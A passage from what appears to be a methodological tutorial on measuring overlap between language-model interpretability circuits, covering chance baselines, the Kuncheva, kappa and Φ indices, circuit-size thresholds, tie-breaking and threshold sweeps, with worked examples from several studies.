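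A tiny p-value also doesn't show which assumption of the null model is wrong. The uniform null assumes that all units are equally likely to be selected and that the selections for the two tasks are independent. Shared machinery specific to the two tasks would violate the second assumption. But if some heads matter for nearly everything the network does, the first assumption is false, and the p-value can be just as small. The figure of 6 × 10⁻³² is therefore the probability of so much overlap under a selection process that few researchers would have thought plausible, not the probability that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits lack a common mechanism.

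### Ratios to chance

Researchers also express overlap as a multiple of the chance level. For two lists of k units, the ratio is t divided by k²/N. If f = t/k is the fraction they share, then

ratio to chance = f · N/k

The ratio therefore depends on N/k as well as on the fraction shared. It reaches its maximum, N/k, when the two lists are identical. For identical lists of 10 units, the overlap is 10 times the level expected by chance in a network of 100 units and 1,000 times that level in a network of 10,000.

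The problem is clear when k is close to the square root of N, as in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the study of sycophancy and lying. The expected overlap is then about one head, so the ratio is roughly the number of shared heads, which can be higher in larger models because their lists are longer.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model (N) | 208 | 5,120 |
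| List length (k) | 15 | 72 |
| Shared heads (t) | 13 | 57 |
| Expected by chance (k²/N) | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Ratio to chance | 12 | 56 |
| Largest possible ratio (N/k) | 13.9 | 71.1 |
| Shared fraction (t/k) | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The overlap in the Llama model is almost five times as strong when measured by the ratio, but slightly weaker when measured by the shared fraction. The paper acknowledges that the ratio rises with √N.

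The same study compares the top 100 features for each task from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into a large dictionary of more specific signals. In a layer of Gemma 2 9B, the two tasks share 38 features, 62 times the number expected by chance. In a layer of Llama 3.3 70B, they share 36, which is 236 times the number expected by chance. The ratios imply that the Llama dictionary is four times as large, so fewer shared features are expected by chance and the ratio is higher despite the slightly smaller overlap.

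Comparing three tasks at once inflates the ratio further. Three random lists of k units share k³/N² units on average. In a model with 5,120 heads and lists of 72, this is 0.014 heads, so a single head on all three lists is 70 times chance. The study reports triple overlaps of up to 1,755 times chance. In a model of that size, that would be about 25 of the 72 heads, or 35%.

Ratios are also unstable when the expected count is small. If the expected overlap is 0.15 features, finding one shared feature instead of none changes the ratio from 0 to more than 6. Reporting the observed and expected counts avoids these problems, and readers can still calculate the ratio from them.

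### Chance-corrected indices

A better way to adjust for chance is to rescale the overlap so that 0 is the random level and 1 is perfect agreement. Statisticians who study feature selection, the choice of which input variables a classifier should use, developed several such indices. Selection algorithms often pick different variables from different samples of the data, and the statisticians wanted to measure how consistent the choices were.

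Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, required three properties of an index for two sets of equal size. It should rise with the number of shared features, its limits should not depend on the size of the sets or the number of features, and its value for random sets should be constant. The general form that she proposed is

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For two sets of size k, the maximum overlap is k and the expected overlap is k²/N, so the index is

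(t − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

In her example, two runs of an algorithm each select three of ten features, and two of the three are the same. The expected overlap is 9/10 = 0.9, so the index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9) = 0.52. The index is negative when the sets share fewer features than expected by chance. Its minimum is −1, reached when each set contains half of the features and the two sets have none in common.

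Kuncheva also generated ten random orderings of the ten features and compared the first k features of each. Her index stayed near zero for every k, but the average IoU rose as k grew. The formula for expected IoU gives about 0.33 for random sets of five out of ten features and about 0.82 for random sets of nine. An uncorrected IoU can therefore make large sets look consistent even when the selection is random.

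Kuncheva's index for the sycophancy and lying lists is 0.86 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model no longer scores higher. These values are almost the same as the shared fractions because the overlap expected by chance is only one head.

### Indices for circuits of unequal size

Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size, but circuits often differ in size. In *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, Nogueira and Brown (2016) listed the properties that a stability measure should have and found that Pearson correlation has all of them. For two circuits, this correlation is the φ given above, which works for any sizes.

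Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, superseded that work with a measure for any number of sets. Let M be the number of circuits, k̄ their average size and pᵢ the fraction of them that contain unit i. The measure is

Φ = 1 − [ (1/N) Σ sᵢ² ] / [ (k̄/N)(1 − k̄/N) ], where sᵢ² = M/(M − 1) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The quantity sᵢ² is the variance of unit i's membership across the circuits. It is zero for a unit in all or none of the circuits, and largest for a unit in half of them. The numerator averages this variance over all units, and the denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. If all the circuits are identical, the numerator is zero and Φ is 1.

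Φ can be positive even when no unit is in every circuit, whereas the IoU of the whole group is then 0. Take the earlier example of three circuits that each contain a different pair from heads 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that the network has ten heads. Heads 1, 2 and 3 each have pᵢ = 2/3 and sᵢ² = 1/3, so the numerator is 0.1. The average size is 2, so the denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and Φ = 1 − 0.1/0.16 = 0.375. This equals the average of Kuncheva's index over the three pairs of circuits, as it always does when circuits are the same size.

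For two circuits, the formula reduces to Kuncheva's with the average size in place of k:

Φ = (t − k̄²/N) / (k̄ − k̄²/N)

Cohen's kappa is older. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree when they sort the same items into categories. Two circuits are like two raters who label every unit "in" or "out". Let p_o be the share of units on which they agree, and let p_e be the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

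κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Most units are outside both circuits, so p_o is high even for unrelated circuits, but so is p_e. For two circuits, the formula simplifies to

κ = (t − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N)

Kappa and Φ differ only in the expected count. Kappa uses ab/N, the exact expected overlap for random circuits of sizes a and b. Φ replaces ab with the square of the average size. When the sizes differ, this makes the expected count slightly too high, so Φ averages slightly below zero for random circuits.

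Both are corrected versions of the Dice coefficient, which is t divided by the average size. Like Dice, neither can reach 1 when the circuits differ in size, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. To test a hypothesis about containment, one can use the smaller circuit's size, a, as the maximum in Kuncheva's general form. This gives a corrected IoM, (t − ab/N)/(a − ab/N), which reaches 1 under full containment.

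### A worked case

The earlier example had circuits of 20 and 60 heads that share 15. Their IoU is 0.23 and their IoM is 0.75 in any model, but the corrected values depend on how many heads the model has.

| | GPT-2 Medium (384 heads) | GPT-2 Small (144 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shared heads | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Ratio to chance | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Φ | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Pearson correlation φ | 0.38 | 0.27 |
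| Corrected IoM | 0.70 | 0.57 |

In GPT-2 Medium, kappa is (15 − 3.125)/(40 − 3.125) = 0.32. With circuits of these sizes, it could not exceed 0.46, its value when the smaller circuit lies entirely within the larger one. In GPT-2 Small, the larger circuit includes 42% of the heads, so chance would produce much of the same overlap.

The correction changes almost nothing for the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. The Dice coefficient is 50/57 = 0.88, and kappa and Φ are both 0.87. The circuits are so small compared with the model that random overlap could account for very little of what they share.

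### What the correction leaves in place

All these indices subtract the overlap expected if every unit were equally likely to be selected. If some units are more likely to be selected than others, the indices subtract too little. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Small each have 20 heads and all 12 MLP blocks, and share 3 heads, close to the 2.8 expected by chance. When heads and MLP blocks are counted together, each circuit has 32 of the 156 components, and the two share 15. The expected overlap is 32²/156 = 6.6, and Kuncheva's index is (15 − 6.6)/(32 − 6.6) = 0.33. The index is well above zero only because both circuits include every MLP block. When only heads are counted, it is 0.01.

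The correction also does not account for noise in circuit discovery. An index of 1 requires identical circuits, but two searches for the same task may select different units if they use different prompts. In Kuncheva's experiment with a spam-detection data set, the selected features became more consistent when she averaged each candidate set's score over 100 evaluations instead of 10, which changed only the precision of the scores. A corrected index of 0.4 between two tasks could therefore mean that they use partly different components, or that the method is so noisy that two circuits for the same task would score only slightly higher.

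N should include only units that the discovery method could select. Including others lowers the expected overlap and raises the corrected index. If a search covers only attention heads, for example, N should not include the MLP blocks.

### Masks over individual parameters

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, compared circuits with the uniform null at a much finer level. Their circuits consist of individual parameters, the numbers that a network learns during training. For each task, they trained a mask over GPT-2's parameters to keep as few of them as possible while preserving the original network's answers. Training stopped when the mask reached a chosen size, such as 5% of the parameters.

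The tasks were classification problems of three kinds. One task was to judge whether statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal" are true. Several were to judge whether a determiner agrees with its noun, as in "this cat" and "these cats". Others came from a collection of questions about a model's behaviour, such as its aversion to risk. Ge and colleagues report accuracy for five of the 5% circuits, each of which scored between 84% and 97% on its own task.

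Ge and colleagues measured overlap as the share of one circuit's parameters that also belong to another. For circuits of equal size this is t/k, and its expected value under the uniform null is k/N, or 5%. They checked this by comparing the real circuits with a randomly selected mask, and the overlaps were within 0.03 percentage points of 5%. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 13% to 18%, about three times the chance level.

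They also compared circuits with 50% of the parameters for three of the tasks. These overlapped by 58% to 61%, against an expected 50%. The different measures give very different impressions of the two sets of results:

| | 5% circuits | 50% circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Expected by chance | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ratio to chance | 2.6 to 3.6 | 1.16 to 1.22 |
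| Kuncheva's index | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.22 |

The shared fraction is about four times as high for the larger circuits, but their ratio of observed to chance overlap is much lower. That ratio cannot exceed two when each circuit contains half the network. Kuncheva's index is low for both sizes and modestly higher for the larger circuits. It is the fairest of these comparisons, although the 50% figures cover fewer tasks.

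Significance tests are almost useless for comparing masks in large networks. In a network of 100 million parameters, two random 5% masks share 5% of their parameters on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 percentage points. An overlap of 5.1% would be ten standard deviations above chance but too small to suggest a common mechanism.

The agreement between the random mask and the 5% prediction confirms the arithmetic, but the parameters in real circuits were not spread evenly across the model. The 5% circuits that Ge and colleagues broke down by type contained 37% of the parameters in the layer-normalization modules, which rescale the vectors between other steps, but only 4% to 5% of those in the attention and MLP modules. This imbalance can't explain the overlap by itself, because layer normalization accounts for well under 0.1% of GPT-2's parameters. Any unevenness within the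 attention and MLP modules could have a much larger effect. Ge and colleagues also note that two closely related agreement tasks sometimes had quite different circuits, while the risk-aversion circuit overlapped more than the others with circuits of all kinds. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that overlap reflects what two particular tasks have in common.

### Ten language tasks in five models

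Hanna and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) test a hypothesis from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond to grammar and word meaning but not to arithmetic, music or reasoning. On this view, formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) is separate from functional competence, which includes reasoning, world knowledge and keeping track of a situation. If language models are organized the same way, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with those for functional tasks.

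The five formal tasks were:

- subject-verb agreement
- choosing the pronoun that matches a gendered noun
- negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context
- hypernymy, such as completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower"
- the Wug Test, which requires the singular or plural of an invented word

The five functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than, naming a country's capital, and entity tracking, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. Hanna and colleagues also included the reverse of the capital task, naming a capital's country. They used 500 examples per task to find a circuit for every task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They calculated the edge IoU of each pair of tasks and averaged it over the models.

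The median IoU was 0.11 overall, 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Under the uniform null, nearly all the overlaps were significantly higher than chance. This is unsurprising, since two random circuits with 3% of the edges each would have an IoU of about 0.015, and many of the circuits were smaller.

However, the hypothesis is about differences between groups of tasks, and the uniform null cannot test it. All pairs overlap far more than the null predicts, including those that should not overlap under the hypothesis. Hanna and colleagues instead compared the groups with one another. They judged the difference between 0.15 and 0.11 to be small and concluded that the overlaps do not support a single formal network.

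The higher overlaps were between tasks with narrower similarities. The two capital tasks, which are almost the same task in opposite directions, had an IoU of 0.43. IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking, which all require the model to pick out an item mentioned earlier in the text, averaged 0.27. When the researchers grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, these sets formed clusters, but the broader clusters mixed formal and functional tasks. The Wug Test, subject-verb agreement and negative polarity items formed a cluster that then merged with Greater-Than, and hypernymy joined the IOI cluster.

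Circuits for formal and functional tasks might overlap because every functional task was written in language, so its circuit might include components for processing sentences. To test this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without sentences. One was simple symbolic arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", which they ran only on the Llama model. The other was to repeat the last of four random tokens. The average IoU between these tasks and the formal ones was still 0.09, almost as high as for functional tasks written in sentences. Sentence processing is therefore unlikely to account for most of the overlap. Edges common to all the circuits, nearly all between MLP blocks, account for some of it, but removing them lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

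The pairwise tests are also not fully independent. Each task's circuit is compared with every other task's, so one circuit with many generally important edges can raise all of its overlaps at once. Hanna and colleagues point out that the significance of an IoU depends on how one models a random circuit. Drawing edges uniformly is the easiest model to calculate, but the drawn edges may lack features that every real circuit has, such as a path from the input to the logits.

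## How circuit size and discovery thresholds change the overlap

The uniform null takes the sizes of the two circuits as given, but the researcher sets them by choosing a discovery threshold. Depending on the threshold, the same attribution scores can yield a circuit of 500 edges or one of 16,000. Changing the threshold therefore changes the IoU of the two circuits, the IoU expected by chance and the highest possible IoU.

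### Threshold rules

| Rule | Same for every task | Can differ between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed top-k | Number of units | Faithfulness |
| Fixed percentage | Share of the model's units | Faithfulness |
| Fixed score cutoff | Lowest score that counts | Size and faithfulness |
| Smallest circuit reaching a set faithfulness | Minimum faithfulness | Size |
| Consensus across examples | Share of examples that must include a unit | Size and faithfulness |

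A fixed top-k gives every circuit the same size, but some tasks need far more units than others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares circuits of 200 edges. In 21 of its 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the model's judgment. In Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough for a human-preference task, so the other 195 edges in that circuit added almost nothing. In Gemma-3-12B, the top edges for the same task recovered almost none of the judgment. A 200-edge circuit can therefore consist mostly of edges the task doesn't need, or fail to do the task, and the IoU doesn't distinguish between these cases.

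A fixed percentage also gives every circuit within a model the same size, and it makes different models easier to compare. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. Random circuits of 20 components would have an expected IoU of 0.045 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest, while random circuits with 10% of the components would have an expected IoU of about 0.05 in both.

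A fixed score cutoff lets circuit size vary, often by a lot. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving to the next cutoff up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. The IoU expected by chance would change by roughly the same factor. Transfer between groups of inputs was much less sensitive to the cutoff, changing by at most 5.5 percentage points.

The faithfulness rule, which Hanna and colleagues applied with a target of 85%, is reasonable because it compares sets of edges that account for a similar share of the model's performance. But circuit sizes then depend on the task, and the search may never reach the target. Sheng and Fu used a version that sets a maximum loss for the circuit. Only 30% of the selected circuits met the strictest limit, 0.04, while 76% met the loosest, 0.20. The average circuit shrank from about 62,000 units at the strictest limit to 41,000 at the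 loosest. The limit also changed which models had the largest circuits. Of three groups, the models trained on a full curriculum ranked first at 0.04 but second at every looser limit.

### Consensus rules

Li and Subramani used a consensus rule to build the circuit for a whole task. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the top K% of components, then kept every component that appeared in at least P% of those circuits. Their main results use K = 10 and P = 50.

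This rule fixes the size of each example's circuit but not the size of the task's circuit. Let k be the number of components in each example circuit, and let f be the share of examples in which a given component appears. The values of f over all components add up to k. Every component in the task circuit has an f of at least P, so the task circuit has at most k/P components. At P = 50%, the task circuit can have up to twice as many components as one example circuit. If every example used different components, the task circuit would be empty. A task whose examples vary more in which components they use will therefore tend to get a smaller circuit, even if each example needs just as many components.

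Raising the consensus threshold P makes the task circuit much smaller. At P = 50%, the median share of an example's heads and MLP blocks that also belong to the task circuit is 88.6%, which implies a task circuit with between 8.9% and 17.7% of the model. At P = 100%, Li and Subramani found a mean share of only 38.5%. Each example's circuit has 10% of the model and includes every component of the task circuit at this threshold, so the task circuit averages 38.5% of 10%, or 3.9% of the model. The expected IoU of two random circuits of these sizes is thus between 0.05 and 0.10 at P = 50% but only 0.02 at P = 100%.

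Neuron circuits shrink much faster. Their median share of 3.9% at P = 50% implies circuits of 0.4% to 0.8% of the neurons, and the share was effectively zero by P = 85%. The expected IoU for circuits of 0.4% to 0.8% is between 0.002 and 0.004. An IoU of 0.02 between two tasks would therefore be at least five times the chance level, even though it would look like zero on a heat map.

Requiring a component in every example also makes the result depend on the number of examples, because adding an example can remove components from the circuit but never add any. Two studies that both use P = 100% therefore have different thresholds in practice if one uses 100 examples and the other uses 1,000.

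*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the consensus idea to analysis settings instead of examples, keeping the edges that appear under at least a chosen share of the settings. A higher share gives a smaller, more stable circuit that accounts for less of the model's behaviour. Consensus is not evidence of stability when the settings are nested. If a researcher takes the top 100, 200 and 500 edges of one ranking and keeps those in all three circuits, the result is always the top 100, because the larger circuits must contain the smallest one.

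### The floor and the ceiling

Circuit size determines both the chance level of IoU, which acts as a floor for interpretation, and its maximum. In the study of formal and functional language tasks by Hanna and colleagues, the circuits for subject-verb agreement and Colored Objects, with 0.71% and 3.00% of the edges, can have an IoU of at most 0.24. Random circuits of these sizes would share 0.0071 × 0.03 = 0.021% of the model's edges, so

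expected IoU ≈ 0.021 / (0.71 + 3.00 − 0.021) = 0.006

For two circuits of these sizes, the study's median IoU of 0.11 would be almost half the maximum possible and about 19 times the chance level, and 52% of the smaller circuit would lie inside the larger one. If each circuit contained 3.00% of the edges, the same IoU would mean that each shares only 20% of its edges with the other.

Rescaling the IoU so that chance is 0 and the maximum is 1, as in the general form of Kuncheva's index, gives 0.45 for the unequal circuits and 0.10 for the equal ones. A heat map of IoUs would show both pairs in the same colour. Calling 0.11 a low overlap is therefore fair for some pairs of tasks and misleading for others.

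The study's node circuits are larger, at about 25% of the model, because choosing a node is like choosing all of its outgoing edges, even if only one matters. Their chance level is about 0.14, so an IoU of 0.11 would be slightly below chance.

If two circuits' sizes add up to more than the number of units in the model, the circuits must overlap. For example, two circuits that each contain 60% of the units must share at least 20% of them, so their IoU is at least 0.20. If the units in each circuit were chosen at random, the IoU would be about 0.43.

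Changing the faithfulness target can move both the floor and the ceiling. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two further versions of GPT-2 Small from the same starting point, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to increase its loss. Both versions solved more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi then ranked each version's edges with EAP-IG and recorded the first circuit size, from a fixed list, that reached each faithfulness target. The last two columns of the table are calculated as if each pair of sizes came from two circuits being compared.

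| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training | Expected IoU | Maximum IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.125 |

At the 85% target, an IoU of 0.10 would be six times the chance level but a tenth of the maximum possible. At 95%, it would be less than twice the chance level and 80% of the maximum. The target also determines which model appears to have the simpler circuit. The ordinary model needs fewer edges at 70%, while the adversarially trained model needs an eighth as many as the ordinary model at 95%. Elimadi regards subgraphs below 85% as too incomplete to count as circuits. The two models tie at 80% and 85%, but the steps between the tested sizes are large, so their circuits may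 still differ in size.

Reducing the number of available units also raises the overlap expected by chance. Sheng and Fu grouped the connections in their circuits by layer and component type, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups in an ordinary model and a sparse one. The average IoU was 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four. Random sets of the same size had IoUs of 0.14 and 0.39, so chance accounts for most of the increase.

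### One task under 7,561 analysis settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much circuits for a single task, IOI in GPT-2 Small, vary with the method of finding them. He combined different attribution methods, ways of disabling edges, corrupted prompts, faithfulness metrics, thresholds, prompt templates and random samples of prompts, taking every option from published software. He fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven attribution methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the results cover the other 7,561.

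The average IoU over all 28.6 million pairs of circuits was 0.14, and the median was 0.04. Only 1% of pairs had an IoU above 0.8. The median circuit had 200 edges. The IoU expected by chance at that size is 0.0031, so the average is about 45 times chance. Mahale cautions that beating chance means little when the chance level is so low.

The factor of 45 results from the mix of circuit sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 27% had 10,000. Two random circuits of 10,000 edges have an expected IoU of 0.18, far above 0.0031. Applying the uniform null to every pair with its actual sizes gives an average expected IoU of about 0.023, and the observed average is about six times that.

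Differences in circuit size also explain much of the low median IoU. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 cannot have an IoU above 0.001, even if the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one. The counts of circuits at each size imply that about 47% of all pairs could not have an IoU above 0.04. The median IoU cannot distinguish circuits that use different edges from small circuits nested in large ones, so it is not enough to support Mahale's description of the circuits as nearly disjoint. A median IoM, or a median IoU for pairs of equal-sized circuits, would be more informative.

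Mahale mainly wanted to know whether different settings lead to the same conclusion about the model. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and circuits could supply part of that documentation. He therefore wrote a program that turns each circuit into a standard claim, consisting of the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen settings give different claims, was 0.73. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed" (41% of settings), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28%), which attributes the same behaviour to the opposite end of the network.

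As a baseline, Mahale replaced every circuit with a random one of the same size and repeated this 1,000 times. The random circuits had a flip rate of 0.68, so claims based on them were more stable than claims based on the discovered circuits. When he compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits gave more stable claims, with a flip rate of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for random ones.

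The large random circuits all yield the same claim, which lowered the pooled flip rate for random circuits. GPT-2 Small has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, and a random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all of them, so every such circuit has the same profile across layers. Circuits of at least 1,000 edges made up 45% of the settings.

| Edges in circuit | Settings | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
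|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison at equal size is fairer, but it averages over very different cases. Circuits of 10 edges make up about half of the equal-size pairs and account for nearly nine tenths of the flips among discovered circuits. Discovered circuits gave more stable claims than random ones up to 200 edges and less stable claims from 500 to 2,000. In the larger range, the stability of the random circuits reflects only how coarse the claims are. The evidence that the discovery methods find something consistent comes from the small circuits.

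Mahale concludes that any study whose settings produce circuits of different sizes should report results separately for each size. Holding size fixed lowered the flip rate from 0.73 to 0.27, while standardizing the faithfulness metric, the most influential single choice, lowered it only to 0.59. The same caution applies to an IoU averaged over many pairs of tasks when the tasks' circuits differ in size.

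The threshold rule also affected which settings survived. It removed 78% of the settings that scored a circuit by how well it worked alone, but only 0.3% of those that scored it by how much damage its removal caused. The removal metric supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, so it has more than twice its intended weight in the pooled figures. The study covers one model and one task, and the flip rates may differ elsewhere.

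### Strong and weak heads

A different threshold can also change which tasks appear most closely related. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) looked for the attention heads that Gemma-9B needs for three tasks. The model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "Leslie isn't firing that actresses", correct sums from incorrect ones, and correct short word problems, such as "Tim has 5 apples and eats 2, leaving him with 3 apples", from incorrect ones.

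They judged the model by its internal activity instead of its answers. They took the final layer's vector at the end of each prompt, reduced it to at most five dimensions and trained a simple classifier to separate correct from incorrect examples. If the classifier did much worse after they disabled some heads, those heads had carried relevant information. To search for these heads, they first disabled five neighbouring layers at a time to find the layers that mattered most. They then tested random subsets of the heads in those layers and discarded subsets that did little to restore the classifier's accuracy.

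Because the search is random, they ran it 20 times per task and counted how often it selected each head. They then compared the tasks at three cutoffs on this selection frequency:

- At 50%, which includes many weaker heads, grammar and arithmetic had an IoU of about 20%, a substantial overlap.
- At 75%, arithmetic and word problems had an IoU of about 10%, and grammar and arithmetic about 9%.
- At 95%, which keeps only the most consistently selected heads, all pairs had minimal overlap.

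Chowdhary and colleagues infer that tasks can share weak heads or strong heads, and that grammar and arithmetic mainly share weak ones. This is plausible, and they could not have inferred it from a single cutoff. A researcher who used only the 50% cutoff would have concluded that grammar and arithmetic are closely related.

The evidence for the reversal is weak, however. If the circuits had 50 heads each, IoUs of 9% and 10% would correspond to eight and nine shared heads, so the reversal could depend on a single head. The selected heads also varied between runs, and there is no chance baseline. A stricter cutoff leaves fewer heads, which lowers the IoU expected by chance, so some decline from 50% to 95% would occur even if the tasks shared weak and strong heads equally. The overlap between grammar and arithmetic fell by more than half between the first two cutoffs, but chance could explain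 an unknown share of that drop because the number of heads at each cutoff is not available.

A head's selection frequency also doesn't measure the size of its effect. If two heads can substitute for each other, a random search may keep one in half of the runs and the other in the rest. Both would then count as weak, although the task depends on having one of them. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that several equivalent circuits may exist for each task.

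### Tied scores at the cutoff

A fixed top-k can create overlap when many units have the same score, as in Sheng and Fu's comparison of an ordinary model with a sparse one. Their two circuits come from different models on the same task, but the same problem would arise with two tasks in one model.

The proofs are in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Sheng and Fu generated the problems from fixed logical rules and randomized the names, so they knew exactly which rules each problem required. Four tasks used a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. Five combined several rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Each model had 1,024 heads, in eight layers of 128. After supervised training, both models were trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct steps.

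Sheng and Fu ranked heads by their number of selected connections and compared the top ten in 16 cases from problems that both models solved and 16 from problems where the models came close. When they broke ties by head number, the average IoU was 0.67 for the solved problems and 0.55 for the near misses. When they broke ties randomly, both averages fell to about 0.03.

Breaking ties by head number can produce overlap. Suppose the same 60 heads tie for the ten places on the list in each model. Software that does this picks the same ten heads in both models, for an IoU of 1. Random choice gives two lists that share 10 × 10/60 ≈ 1.7 heads on average, for an IoU of about 0.09. The heads' scores are the same under either method and don't show which of the 60 heads matter most.

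A significance test did not expose the problem. For the solved problems, Sheng and Fu drew random lists from the 31 heads that had appeared on any of the real lists. The random lists had an average IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for the real lists (p < 0.001). The test correctly rejected the hypothesis that the software had chosen the heads independently at random. But the choices were dependent because of how the heads were numbered, which the random lists ignored. A null model for top-k lists needs to use the same tie-breaking rule as the real analysis, or the analysis needs to break ties at random.

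Sheng and Fu also scored individual weights with a method based on EAP-IG and added up the scores for each head, which left no ties at the cutoff. The average IoU of the top ten heads was 0.006, almost the same as the 0.005 expected for random lists. They ran this analysis on a different pair of trained models, so it is not an exact repeat, but it supports the low figure over the high one. The connection counts were too coarse to determine which ten heads rank highest, but they were still related to importance. In the ordinary model, 31 of the 90 selections (ten heads for each of nine tasks) were among the 100 heads whose removal did the most damage, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

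Ties are most likely when the score is a count, such as the number of connections through a head or the number of runs that selected it. Attribution scores from EAP-IG are continuous and rarely tie exactly. Near-ties can still make membership of the list unstable. However, small random errors in the scores do not push two lists towards the same units, as breaking ties by a fixed numbering would.

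### Reading a threshold sweep

No single threshold is clearly right, so it is natural to repeat the comparison at many thresholds. The results should include the number of shared units at each size and the number expected by chance, since raw IoU can rise with k just because the chance level rises. If the circuits differ in size, the results should also include the maximum possible IoU.

Two hypothetical pairs of tasks in GPT-2 Small illustrate what a sweep can add.

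| | Top 100 edges | Top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by pair A | 40 (IoU 0.25) | 150 (IoU 0.08) |
| Shared by pair B | 5 (IoU 0.03) | 400 (IoU 0.25) |
| Expected by chance | 0.3 (IoU 0.002) | 31 (IoU 0.016) |

Both pairs overlap far more than chance at both sizes. The tasks in pair A share many of their most important edges but relatively few of the others, while the tasks in pair B share mostly edges of middling importance. The more similar pair would therefore be A in a study that used only the top 100 edges, but B in one that used only the top 1,000.

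The same plot should also show the faithfulness of each circuit. If 100 edges recover 20% of the behaviour on one task and 90% on another, then an overlap at k = 100 compares a fragment with a nearly complete circuit. A second sweep, over faithfulness targets, would avoid this, but the circuits would then differ in size. The sweep over k tests whether the most important edges are the same across tasks, while the sweep over faithfulness tests whether the sets of edges that suffice for each task are the same.

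Agreement between neighbouring thresholds is weak evidence of robustness. The top 200 edges contain all of the top 150, so the two overlaps are bound to be similar. For a related reason, Mahale calculated no p-values across analysis settings, which form a designed grid rather than a random sample.

A hypergeometric p-value is valid only if the researcher chose k without looking at the overlap. A sweep makes it tempting to try many values of k and report only the most impressive result, which raises the chance of a false positive. For ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Tests on nested circuits are correlated, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

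Choosing k by another measure has the same effect and also biases the choice towards certain sizes. The largest IoU tends to occur at a large k, where the chance level is high, while the largest ratio to chance tends to occur at a small k, because the maximum ratio is N/k.

One solution is to include the search for the best k in the test:

1. Calculate the p-value at every k in the sweep for the real pair of tasks, and record the smallest.
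2. Generate two random rankings of the units from the null model, run the same sweep on them, and record their smallest p-value.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 9,999.
4. Count the random sweeps whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the real one. Add 1 and divide by 10,000.

The result is a valid p-value for the whole sweep under that null model, however strongly the individual tests are correlated.

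The other solution is to choose the threshold without looking at the overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits for five groups of inputs, including a control group. It sets each model's threshold using only the size and faithfulness of the control group's circuit, on data used for nothing else, and then applies that threshold to all five groups. This rules out tuning the threshold to make the other groups' circuits look more or less alike.

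## Why unequal importance raises overlap between any two tasks

The uniform null gives every component the same chance of entering a circuit, but some components have high attribution scores on almost every task. Most circuits contain these components, so two circuits can overlap far more than the uniform null predicts even if their tasks have nothing specific in common.

### Heavy-tailed scores

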